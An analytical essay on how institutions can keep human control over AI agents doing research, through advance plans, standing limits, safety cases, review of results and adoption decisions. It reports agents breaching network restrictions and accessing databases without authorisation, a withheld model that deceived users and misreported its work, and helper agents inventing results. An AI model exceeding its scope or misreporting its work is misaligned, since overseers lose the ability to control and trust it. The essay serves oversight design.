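| Hypothesis | Training on 2,000 honest progress reports cuts false claims from 40% to 30% or less | Some kind of training makes the model more honest |
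| Methods allowed | Up to 20 training runs on one named model, with data from two named sources | Whatever the agent finds useful |
| Measure of success | False claims on 500 impossible tasks that the agent has never seen | A benchmark that the agent picks |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 20 runs or 48 hours; pause and call a person if false claims pass 60% | Stop when the result looks good or the budget runs out |
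| Changes | The agent may adjust training settings; a new model, data source or measure needs approval | The agent revises the plan and reports what it changed |

A fall to only 35% would fail the tight hypothesis, whereas under the loose one an agent could present almost any improvement as a success. The test also needs enough tasks. With 500 tasks, chance alone could produce a difference of about six percentage points between two tests, so a ten-point fall would stand out. With 50 tasks, chance could produce a difference of about 19 points, so the test could not settle the question.

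The agent must not use the final test to choose among its methods. If it ran 20 useless methods through separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Under the tight plan, the agent compares its methods on practice tasks and runs only the best one through the final test, which keeps the risk of a false pass at 5%. File permissions can enforce this rule, as they did in Chen and colleagues' study.

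The limits of 20 runs and 48 hours stop the agent from repeating runs until it gets a good score by luck. The 60% trigger returns the decision to a person if training makes the model much more deceptive. NIH set a similar trigger for EcoHealth but relied on EcoHealth to report when it was met. Here, the software that schedules the runs should itself measure the figure and pause the work if the trigger is met.

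A reasonable rule is to require fresh approval for any change that could make a failure look like a success or let the work do more harm. The agent can alter the training settings freely, because the final test will show whether the changes helped. But if it replaces the test, nobody can tell whether the model improved or the test became easier. Switching to a more capable model also needs approval, because a training method that accidentally makes a small model deceptive could do real damage in a powerful one.

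A plan can be too tight, because an agent that may test only one idea can't follow up a surprising observation. In Chen and colleagues' results, the choice of measures mattered far more than the choice of methods, which suggests being strict about measures and relaxed about methods. A loose plan suits early exploration, provided someone retests the findings under a tight plan before anyone relies on them.

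Approving plans takes far fewer decisions than reading results. If each plan in the invented programme produces 20 results, the 400 weekly results come from 20 plans, or four for each of the five reviewers. Amendments could reduce the saving, because three requests per plan would add 60 decisions a week. If fixed measures and locked tests prevented 6 of the 20 serious errors, the error rate would fall from 5% to 3.5%, and the company would still have all 400 results. The other 14 errors might come from faulty data or broken code, which reviewers can't detect from a plan.

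### What advance approval changes in science

Scientific journals have tried advance approval on a large scale through Registered Reports. Reviewers judge the question, methods and planned analysis before the researchers collect any data. If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence. Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* that this removes the incentive to hide disappointing results or to invent a hypothesis afterwards that fits them.

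*Practical routes to preregistration* says that after approval, authors can make only minor changes to the protocol, and only with the editor's consent. They may add unplanned analyses if they label them as such. Reviewers then compare the finished paper with the plan. Under one set of *Registered Reports Guidelines*, they check that the hypotheses are unchanged, that the authors followed the procedures precisely and that the study passed its quality checks. One such check is a positive control, a case in which the method should find an effect. In the sample plan, this could be a model that people have trained to make false claims. If the test does not catch that model, people cannot rely on a good score on the test.

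Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the results of Registered Reports and ordinary papers in psychology. Chambers and Tzavella report that 56% of the Registered Reports failed to confirm their first hypothesis, against 4% of the ordinary papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* gives the sample sizes as 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers.

Chance cannot explain a gap this large, but advance approval may not have caused all of it. Researchers who know that a journal will publish any outcome may test riskier hypotheses, which fail more often. The format may also attract careful authors who would have reported their failures anyway. Nosek et al. (2022) proposed a randomised trial of Registered Reports, which could separate the format's effect from differences between authors who choose it and those who don't.

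The European Journal of Parapsychology, which published both formats for 17 years until 1992, provides a partial check on the first explanation. Wiseman and colleagues, in *Registered reports*, found that 28.4% of the statistical tests in its ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4% in its Registered Reports. If psychic powers do not exist, about 5% of such tests should be significant by chance. Only the Registered Reports' rate is statistically compatible with that figure. Riskier hypotheses are unlikely to explain the difference, because hardly any hypothesis in either group had much chance of being true. More careful authors could still account for some of it.

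Registering a plan that no one has to approve appears to have less effect than a Registered Report. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had won a prize or badge for publicly registering a plan with similar studies that had no registered plan. The registered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower. In a Registered Report, a reviewer can reject the plan, and the authors know that a negative result will not prevent publication. The comparison between preregistration and Registered Reports is indirect, since it relies on analyses of different papers, and it cannot show which of those two features matters more.

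This control does not seem to make research duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports against 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

Agents have no careers to protect, but developers train and select them for high scores, which can produce the same bias. An institution that approves research plans in advance should therefore also reward agents whether or not their hypotheses succeed. But it should not give up the power to reject work over its results or over new doubts about its methods, as editors of Registered Reports do. It needs that power in case its agents find something dangerous.

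### Stopping a study halfway

Journals do not monitor Registered Reports while the data come in, but many clinical trials have a board that does this, usually called a data and safety monitoring board. Its members are doctors and statisticians independent of the people running the trial. They see the results so far for each treatment, while the investigators usually do not. They can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment is harming patients, if it works so well that withholding it from the other patients would be wrong, or if the trial is unlikely to give an answer. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped testing two drugs for irregular heartbeat, which doctors had widely prescribed in the hope of preventing deaths, because more patients had died on them than on a placebo.

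Monitoring boards usually advise the trial's sponsor, who makes the final decision. They also have to allow for the fact that checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. If a board tested the growing data five times at the 5% significance level, it would wrongly declare a difference in about 14% of trials where none existed. Boards therefore usually require much stronger evidence at an early check than at the end.

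In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people had no described role during the runs. A monitoring board could fill that gap in projects where an intermediate result might be dangerous. Trial boards meet every few months, which is too infrequent for a run that lasts two days, so a trigger such as the 60% limit would have to pause the run until a board member had looked at the data. That member's own project should not depend on the method succeeding.

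### What agents may do without asking

Standing limits are the counterpart of rules of engagement. A usable set separates what an agent may do unasked, what needs a person's permission and what is forbidden throughout a run. The agent in the sample plan might be allowed to read the approved data, write code in its own workspace and start training runs within its budget without asking. It would need permission to use another team's data or exceed its budget. It would be forbidden to change the final test, edit its own logs or contact systems outside the company.

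The choice of category should depend mainly on whether anyone could undo the action and whether it affects people outside the project. The middle category has to stay small. If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform asked for permission once a day and each answer took a minute, the answers would take 500 hours a day, a full working day for more than 60 people. Staff who receive that many requests will probably start approving them without reading.

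The simplest way to impose a limit on an agent is to write it into the agent's instructions, but it may not last. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after some staff used it and saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. An agent may therefore start work with a limit and later act as if the limit did not exist, although nobody has lifted it.

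OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that follows its work from start to finish and can pause a session if the model seems to be bypassing a limit. The user then decides whether to let the model continue. This is a real human decision, but the user wants the task finished, so it is a weaker safeguard than a decision by someone outside the project.

A technical barrier doesn't depend on the agent's memory, but its designers have to anticipate every way round it. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has its strongest models continuously try to escape the training system, so that engineers can find gaps before a model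 gets through one during a training run.

### When agents went beyond their scope

These failures were part of a wider pattern in 2026 of agents doing things nobody had authorised. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California was suing OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That count is one party's claim, and even if both sides agreed on it, calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs in which agents stayed within their limits.

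On 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

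Scope violations and false reports make each other worse. Someone who relies only on an agent's own report can't tell that the agent exceeded its scope if the report is false. Enforcing any standing limit therefore requires logs that the agent can't edit.

The model had improved in another respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that it was less prone to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain found it hard to balance persistence against staying within scope. A missing file and a denied permission both block an agent's task, so training a model to get past obstacles may also teach it to get past limits. This is a reason to test persistence and respect for limits together, since an improvement in one may hide a decline in the other.

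The decision shows that a company can refuse to release a model because the model does not reliably stay within limits, even when it is better at its work. But OpenAI made the decision only after training the model, and withholding a model from release does not by itself restrict what the company does with it internally. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base.

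### A safety case before training

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier gate. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

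The case would cover how developers train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the approval process. A colleague outside the group that wrote the case looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

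This is a stronger gate than the one in the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities. That policy required safeguards during development only for models that reached its highest risk level, and it let the company's leaders reject their safety advisers' recommendations. Under the new guidelines, one objection from the head of safety would stop a run.

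The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to release. It added that its advisory group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open who decides when it will.

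The main objection is that nobody knows how to write a convincing safety case. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans under which outside auditors must accept a safety case before a company deploys a model. He argues that reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under strong pressure to continue, so dangerous work would be approved and go ahead. He also objects that checks on deployment come too late and miss other dangers, such as the theft of a company's discoveries. OpenAI's proposal partly avoids the timing problem because it applies during training, but the first objection applies fully, and is stronger here because the company would judge its own case.

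*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) identifies a more basic difficulty. People writing a safety case must decide which parts of the world belong to the system and under what conditions they claim it is safe. A case for a training run might assume that the agents cannot reach the internet. The gap that an agent found in September would have invalidated that assumption and any part of the argument that relied on it. If the writers instead include everything that an agent could affect through the internet, they have to answer for risks they cannot control.

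A weak safety case can still be useful if it lists its assumptions, because a colleague can then challenge a specific claim and the company knows which discovery should halt the run. The safety case becomes harmful when managers treat it as proof that the run is safe. Mowshowitz worries that listing known risks cannot show that the list is complete. He would also count an agent's attempt to break a limit as an incident even if a barrier stopped it, which makes sense because the attempt shows that only the barrier prevented the breach.

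Industry-wide rules are further off. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability level. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this requirement.

### Whether the limits bind

A tight plan meets the five conditions better than a frontier training run does. The sample plan fixes one model, two data sources and one test, so its approver can foresee most of what the agent might do, though not what it will find. A safety case for a frontier run covers an enormous number of actions across many tasks. Approving it is closer to approving a kill box than a target, and approval limits the effects only if containment makes every outcome tolerable.

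OpenAI's guidelines are strongest on keeping approvals up to date, since a newly discovered flaw is supposed to halt the runs that depend on the old argument. An institution could apply the same rule to ordinary research plans, so that each plan expires if the agent changes the model or data source without approval.

The written dissent is a good answer to the problem seen in Kabul, where everyone relied on the same belief. It is more useful if the dissenter has independent information than if they only reread the training team's evidence. All three people who can veto a run work for the company that loses time and money if they do. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and data, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. As ITPro describes them, the agreements provide for access and public reports but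 don't give the organisations the power to stop training.

Within the company, the senior leader in charge of a run would answer for all of it, including the safety case and the response to any incident. This would reportedly count in the leader's performance reviews, though the employer would still decide how much weight to give a failure. People harmed outside the company would have to rely on the courts or regulators.

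The hardest condition to meet is that limits must reach whoever acts, in a form they can apply. An institution can test this by setting up situations in which breaking a limit would help an agent finish its task, and counting how often it tries. This takes many trials. If an agent breaks no limits in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 300 of 30,000 agents in the same situation would break the limit. The result is even less reassuring if the agent can tell it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real work.

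## Control through review of results

Unlike a funder or someone who approves a plan, a reviewer can examine the finding itself and block its use. How much control this gives depends on how often reviewers notice serious errors and how many results they review.

### What a reviewer can check

In the sample plan from the scoping stage, an agent trains a small model to make fewer false claims about its own work. Suppose the agent reports that the rate of false claims fell from 40% to 30%. A reviewer can read the write-up, inspect the code and data, or have someone rerun the experiment.

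| Check | Cost | What it could catch here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-up | About two hours | A test with only 50 tasks, too few to support the claim | Whatever the agent left out, such as 15 failed attempts |
| Code and data | Hours to days | Test tasks that leaked into the training data | Runs that the agent deleted |
| Repeat of the experiment | Computing time and the work of setting it up | A fall that came from luck | A flawed measure, which gives the same wrong answer again |

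The two-hour figure comes from a British Medical Journal trial, cited in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, in which reviewers took just under two hours on average, with or without training. The time needed to read code varies far more. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examined 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The median paper came with 18 code files, and one came with 8,285. Repeating an experiment is quick with small models like those in Chen and colleagues' study, but many experiments take days.

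A flawed measure can pass all three checks. If the small model learned to leave failed tasks unmentioned instead of reporting the failures, it would make fewer false claims in every repeat. A reviewer would need a different test to notice this, such as Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmark.

Most peer review covers only the write-up. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not ask them to verify every line.

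### Errors planted in medical papers

Researchers can measure how well reviewers read a write-up by putting errors into it. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight areas of weakness and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. The trial also tested hiding the authors' names and making reviewers sign their reports, but neither significantly changed the number of weaknesses reviewers found.

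In a larger experiment, published in 2008 and described in *Keep calm and carry on*, Schroter and colleagues put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and recruited more than 600 BMJ reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and they found an average of 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the papers reported randomised trials, which are a familiar kind of study with well-known standards. Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Impact of interventions* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no improvement in their reports, although the results varied too much to exclude a modest benefit.

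A single reader of a write-up therefore misses about two-thirds or more of its serious errors. This somewhat overstates how weak review is, because a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws may recommend rejection and stop looking. It is less clear what the figures imply for agents' work, because people chose the planted errors. Reviewers would do worse if agents' own mistakes are harder to spot, as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

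Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers used to treat clear prose and thorough description as signs of careful work, which was reasonable while good writing took effort. AI can now produce both for any paper, so Kostakos recommends that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. Reviewers who relied on these signs may do worse on agents' papers than the medical experiments suggest, but we can't tell from either experiment how much worse.

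### Two committees, one paper

The organisers of NeurIPS twice tested whether reviewers agree with each other by sending about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%) in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they differed on 203 of 882 (23.0%) in 2021. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have differed on 35.1%. The 2021 figure includes 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

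Much of the disagreement was about merit, which may matter little to an institution that only wants to catch serious errors. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation in scores reflected opinions peculiar to one reviewer. When the 2021 organisers asked the people in charge of disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline.

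Some disagreements did concern errors. One committee would find an incorrect proof or a faulty method that the other had missed. The organisers judged that four papers accepted by one committee had a fatal flaw, and rejected them. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, much as a safety reviewer decides which work needs a closer look. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

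Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. They judged quality by later citations, an imperfect guide to whether a paper is right. Review used for control is mainly meant to reject bad work, so failing to identify good papers matters less for control than for researchers' careers.

Both experiments predate research papers written by agents, so they show how noisy human review is but not how it responds to agents' work. An institution can use the same method to measure that response. In 2021, duplicating a tenth of the papers added about 10% to the reviewing work. *The Review Lottery* (2026) tries to estimate the same noise from a conference's ordinary records, and its simulation comes close to the 2021 result.

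### Agents' papers before the people who knew the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written work more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They found two teams with unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each team's main research question to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to GPUs. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' paper as a conference reviewer would.

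Both papers were rejected, one with a score of 2 out of 6 and the other with a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. In one paper, the agents tried a few ways to detect a certain kind of change in data, failed, and concluded that no method of that type could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

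These faults were in the choice of experiments and the reasoning. The agents supplied code that reproduced every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. A reviewer who only reran the code would probably have passed both papers.

The write-ups contradict part of Kostakos' argument. The first versions were so hard to follow that the researchers asked for a rewrite, and the reviewers still found the new versions dense. Agents' prose may be polished or impenetrable, and a reviewer can infer little about the experiment from either quality.

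This kind of review took days and required someone who had already spent months on the question, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. The reviewers knew that agents had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults, and the team plans to test newer models.

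The study gives good evidence that experts can recognise weak research by agents, but no evidence about whether they would notice one serious error in an otherwise strong paper. Noticing such an error is harder, and it will become the usual task if agents improve.

### When output grows faster than the reviewers

Reviewers may do worse in practice than in an experiment because they have too much to read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

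The company reached its goal in ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests at first and 21% at the end. They approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both at first and at the end.

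Coverage at this company was therefore 68% or 21%, depending on whether an approval without comments counts as an examination. Some of these approvals follow a careful reading, but nobody can tell which. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments each month while approving about twice as many changes without comment, which suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention.

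Code quality did not visibly decline. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. Perhaps much of the lost human review had added little, or the AI reviewers replaced it adequately. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects, security incidents and problems that make code harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

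Their reassuring result applies poorly to research. When a feature breaks, people tend to complain and somebody reverses the change, but a false finding may draw no complaints because the people who rely on it have no independent way of knowing the right answer.

### Whether AI reviewers help

AI systems can read everything, and the best ones now find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All the systems together caught 93, because they found partly different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

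This is well above the human rate in the medical experiments, but the comparison is loose because the papers and errors differed. Litvak also did not count false alarms, and a system that objects to everything will catch many errors. To account for this, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also ran each reviewer on clean copies of the papers. One of their reviewers searches for cited papers and checks numbers by running code.

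Weaker systems can be nearly useless as reviewers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 conference submissions, and two openly available models found 12.1% of them. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify the paper raised this to 22.2%. The models also gave high average scores to every group of papers, including those the conference had rejected. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that AI reviewers struggled to spot contradictions that another AI had written into papers, even though many of the insertions were awkwardly worded.

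In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's points to be correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Fewer of GPT-5.2's points were correct, though (86% compared with 92%). About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in any human review. Because all the papers were eventually published, the study shows that AI can help improve sound papers but does not show that it can stop bad ones.

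Some evaluations test whether AI reviewers agree with the judgments of conferences and readers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports 66% to 83% accuracy on signals such as acceptance decisions and citations. This agreement is weak evidence that AI reviews papers well, because a second committee would reverse half of the acceptances.

There is less evidence that AI reviews change what people decide. The AAAI conference had an AI system review all 22,977 submissions to its main track for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 54% of respondents found the reviews useful, but 49% thought they had overlooked points that a person would have caught, and only 14% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. In 2025 another conference, ICLR, ran a randomised trial in which AI suggested improvements to reviews that people had already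 submitted. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports that the trial covered more than 20,000 reviews and that the suggestions made reviews clearer and better organised, but a clearer review may still miss an error.

### Shared mistakes

An AI reviewer adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the paper. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of comparisons, while two human reviewers did so in 3%. Three approvals from AI systems should therefore count for less than three from people. More generally, Cortes and Lawrence write that "Consistency does not imply correctness". For example, two committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would always agree.

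A reviewer similar to the agent can still catch its errors. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly refused to recommend acceptance of papers that the same model had written, and it raised many of the objections that human experts raised later. The lead agent also caught all five cases the researchers found in which its helpers had invented or misreported results. This shows that a model can find some of its own faults when it starts fresh and is told to look for them. However, the AI reviewer never reviewed a good paper, so it might have rejected any paper it was given.

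*AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform for human and AI authors, reports that its AI reviewers gave AI-generated submissions lower average scores than human ones. This is evidence against favouritism, but AI reviewers could still share blind spots with AI authors. For example, a reviewer may mark a paper down for its style and still overlook a faulty dataset.

None of these trials settles the question. A better trial would collect serious errors that agents made unprompted and a later experiment exposed, then compare how often the model that made them and other models find them. Until someone runs such a trial, an institution should use a reviewer model from a different developer and give it evidence that the author agent did not write, such as system logs.

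The approved plan can help the reviewer catch omissions, which every system in Litvak's test failed to do. If the plan specified a test on 500 tasks and at most 20 training runs, the reviewer knows to look for both in the report. Without the plan, the reviewer has to guess what might be missing.

Criticism also has to lead to action. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study answered serious objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same weak approach. They gave too much weight to one lenient AI tool that recommended accepting early drafts. Review can't stop an author who can choose among reviewers or decide what counts as an answer.

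### Forty results out of 400

In the invented programme, the five reviewers could look at all 400 weekly results only by spending half an hour on each. Suppose that a proper check of the write-up, code and data takes five hours. Each reviewer can then do eight a week, and

coverage = (5 × 8) / 400 = 40 / 400 = 10%

Coverage would rise to 25% if reviewers read only the write-ups, at two hours each, and fall to about 3% if each review took two working days. An institution that reports its coverage should therefore also say what its reviewers did.

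The next decision is which 40 results to check. As in the funding example, suppose that one line of work produces 100 of the 400 results and 12 of the 20 serious errors.

| Policy | Results produced | Serious errors in reviewed work | Serious errors in unreviewed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 40 at random | 400 | 2 | 18 |
| Review 40 from the risky line | 400 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| Review 30 from the risky line and 10 from the rest | 400 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
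| Produce only 40 and review them all | 40 | 2 | 0 |

These are averages, and they count the errors that reviewers have a chance to catch. At the rate in Schroter and colleagues' experiment, reviewers would catch fewer than a third of those errors.

Random sampling stops few errors, and in about one week in nine the sample would contain none of the 20 errors. Its main use is to measure the error rate. This takes time, because two errors in 40 results are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. After ten weeks, 20 errors in 400 sampled results would narrow the range to 3% to 8%. Any errors the reviewers miss would make the estimate too low.

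Concentrating on the risky line gives reviewers more than twice as many errors to find. But the managers would learn nothing about the other 300 results, and might keep treating them as safe after they had become worse. Making ten reviews a week random would protect against about one fewer error, but would give the managers at least a slow warning if those results got worse.

An AI reviewer could choose the 40 results for people to check, but how much this helps depends on how often it flags sound results. Suppose it flags 71% of the serious errors, as Litvak's best system did with planted ones. If it also flags 5% of sound results, it will flag about 33 results, and people can check them all, including 14 with serious errors. If it flags half of the sound results, the list grows to about 204. People can then check only a fifth of the list and would find about three serious errors, hardly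 better than with a random sample. In either case, people would never see the errors the AI misses unless they also reviewed some unflagged results.

Slowing production is the only policy in the table that leaves nothing unreviewed, but the company would lose 342 of its 380 sound results each week. Reviewing all 400 results at the same depth would take 50 reviewers. A less drastic rule would let agents produce results without limit but forbid anyone, including other agents, to rely on a result before a person has reviewed it. The number of unreviewed results would grow by 360 a week, which is tolerable if most of them turn out not to matter.

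He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and to decide in advance what may pass without a human reviewer. In the invented programme, it would be sensible to first review every result that would lead to something irreversible, then spend most of the remaining time on lines of research with a poor record and keep about ten reviews for a random sample. If the irreversible cases alone exceed 40 a week, the company should slow down, because reviewers could not check them all however the cases were selected.

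### What a passed review is worth

Review satisfies the first of the five conditions better than any earlier stage when someone has properly examined the result, because the reviewer has seen exactly what people will rely on. The other 360 results meet the condition only if an earlier limit made every possible outcome acceptable. A company that says "our results go through human review" because it reviewed 40 of them claims control it does not have over the rest.

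The approval of a result, like the approval of a plan, should lapse if an agent changes the data or code, or if someone finds a fault in a dataset behind the result. The company therefore needs a record of the data used for each result.

The reviewer's verdict also has to reach whoever uses the result next, which in automated research is often another agent. A warning in an email will not stop an agent that reads results from a shared folder. The software should withhold rejected work and give unreviewed work a label that agents cannot remove.

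Reviewers meet the fourth condition only if they have enough time and some evidence from outside the author's account. Five hours with the code and logs may be enough for many results, but half an hour with an agent's summary is not. The institution should record how long each review took and how often reviewers refused approval, because a long run of approvals without comment could mean either that the work is excellent or that nobody is reading it.

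Reviewers can answer only for the results that reached them, so making them sign their reports does not settle who answers for the outcome. Signing also did not help Godlee's reviewers find more weaknesses. The more senior person who decided that five people would be enough for 400 results a week should answer for the errors in the 360 that nobody read.

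## Control through publication and release into use

An institution can publish a result, delay it or withhold part of it, and can later correct or retract it. In public science, most of a finding's effect comes after publication, because few people outside the laboratory can use it before then. But an AI company can change how it trains a model on the day an agent reports a better method, and it may never publish that method. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an OpenAI model kept producing mathematical proofs inside the company while mathematicians were still arguing about the one the company had announced.

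### The decision to adopt a result

For an unpublished result, the control that matters is the decision to adopt it, meaning to let it change a training method, a program or a policy. The person accountable for what would change should make this decision: the head of training for a new training method, the owner of a program for a change to its code, and the responsible executive for a finding that would relax a safety policy. The leader of the project that produced the result should not make it, because they have too much to gain from adoption.

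A company can also adopt a result without anyone deciding to, for example when one agent finds another's result in a shared folder and builds on it. Adoption is even easier to miss when the result is negative. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study concluded on thin evidence that no method of a certain type could work. A company that believed them would have stopped trying such methods, and no code or policy would have changed to show it. The company therefore also needs to record when it drops a line of work because of a result.

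For the sample plan, in which an agent reduces a small model's false claims about its own work, a record might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | Version 3 of the report; false claims fell from 40% to 30% |
| What changes | Training of one small coding model, and no other |
| Evidence read | Write-up, code, logs and a repeat by another team; five hours |
| Known doubts | The model may leave failures unmentioned; nobody has tried the method on a larger model |
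| Decision | Approved by the head of training, by name; a named reviewer from another project could have refused |
| Grounds for reversal | False claims above 35% in a monthly test, or a fault in either data source |
| Means of reversal | Restore the stored earlier model and tell the two teams that use the new one |
| Expiry | Six months, or any change of model |

The two entries on reversal are the easiest to leave out and the hardest to reconstruct later, when several teams may depend on the new model.

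Because companies adopt few of their results, this gate can have much better coverage than general review. Suppose the company in the invented programme adopts 20 of its 400 weekly results, and one of the 20 contains a serious error. Its reviewers can make 40 thorough checks a week, enough for two reviewers to examine each adopted result. If each reviewer catches a third of serious errors and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one catches the error is 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. If the company spread the 40 checks at random over all 400 results, the chance would be about 1 in 30.

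The real gain would probably be smaller. Two reviewers often miss the same error, and adopted results may be less reliable than average, because a surprisingly good result is more tempting to use and more likely to be a mistake.

### Two papers on bird flu

The best-known attempt to control research at the last stage involved two studies of H5N1 bird flu. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams sent their papers to Science and Nature. The US government then asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on research that could be misused, to review them.

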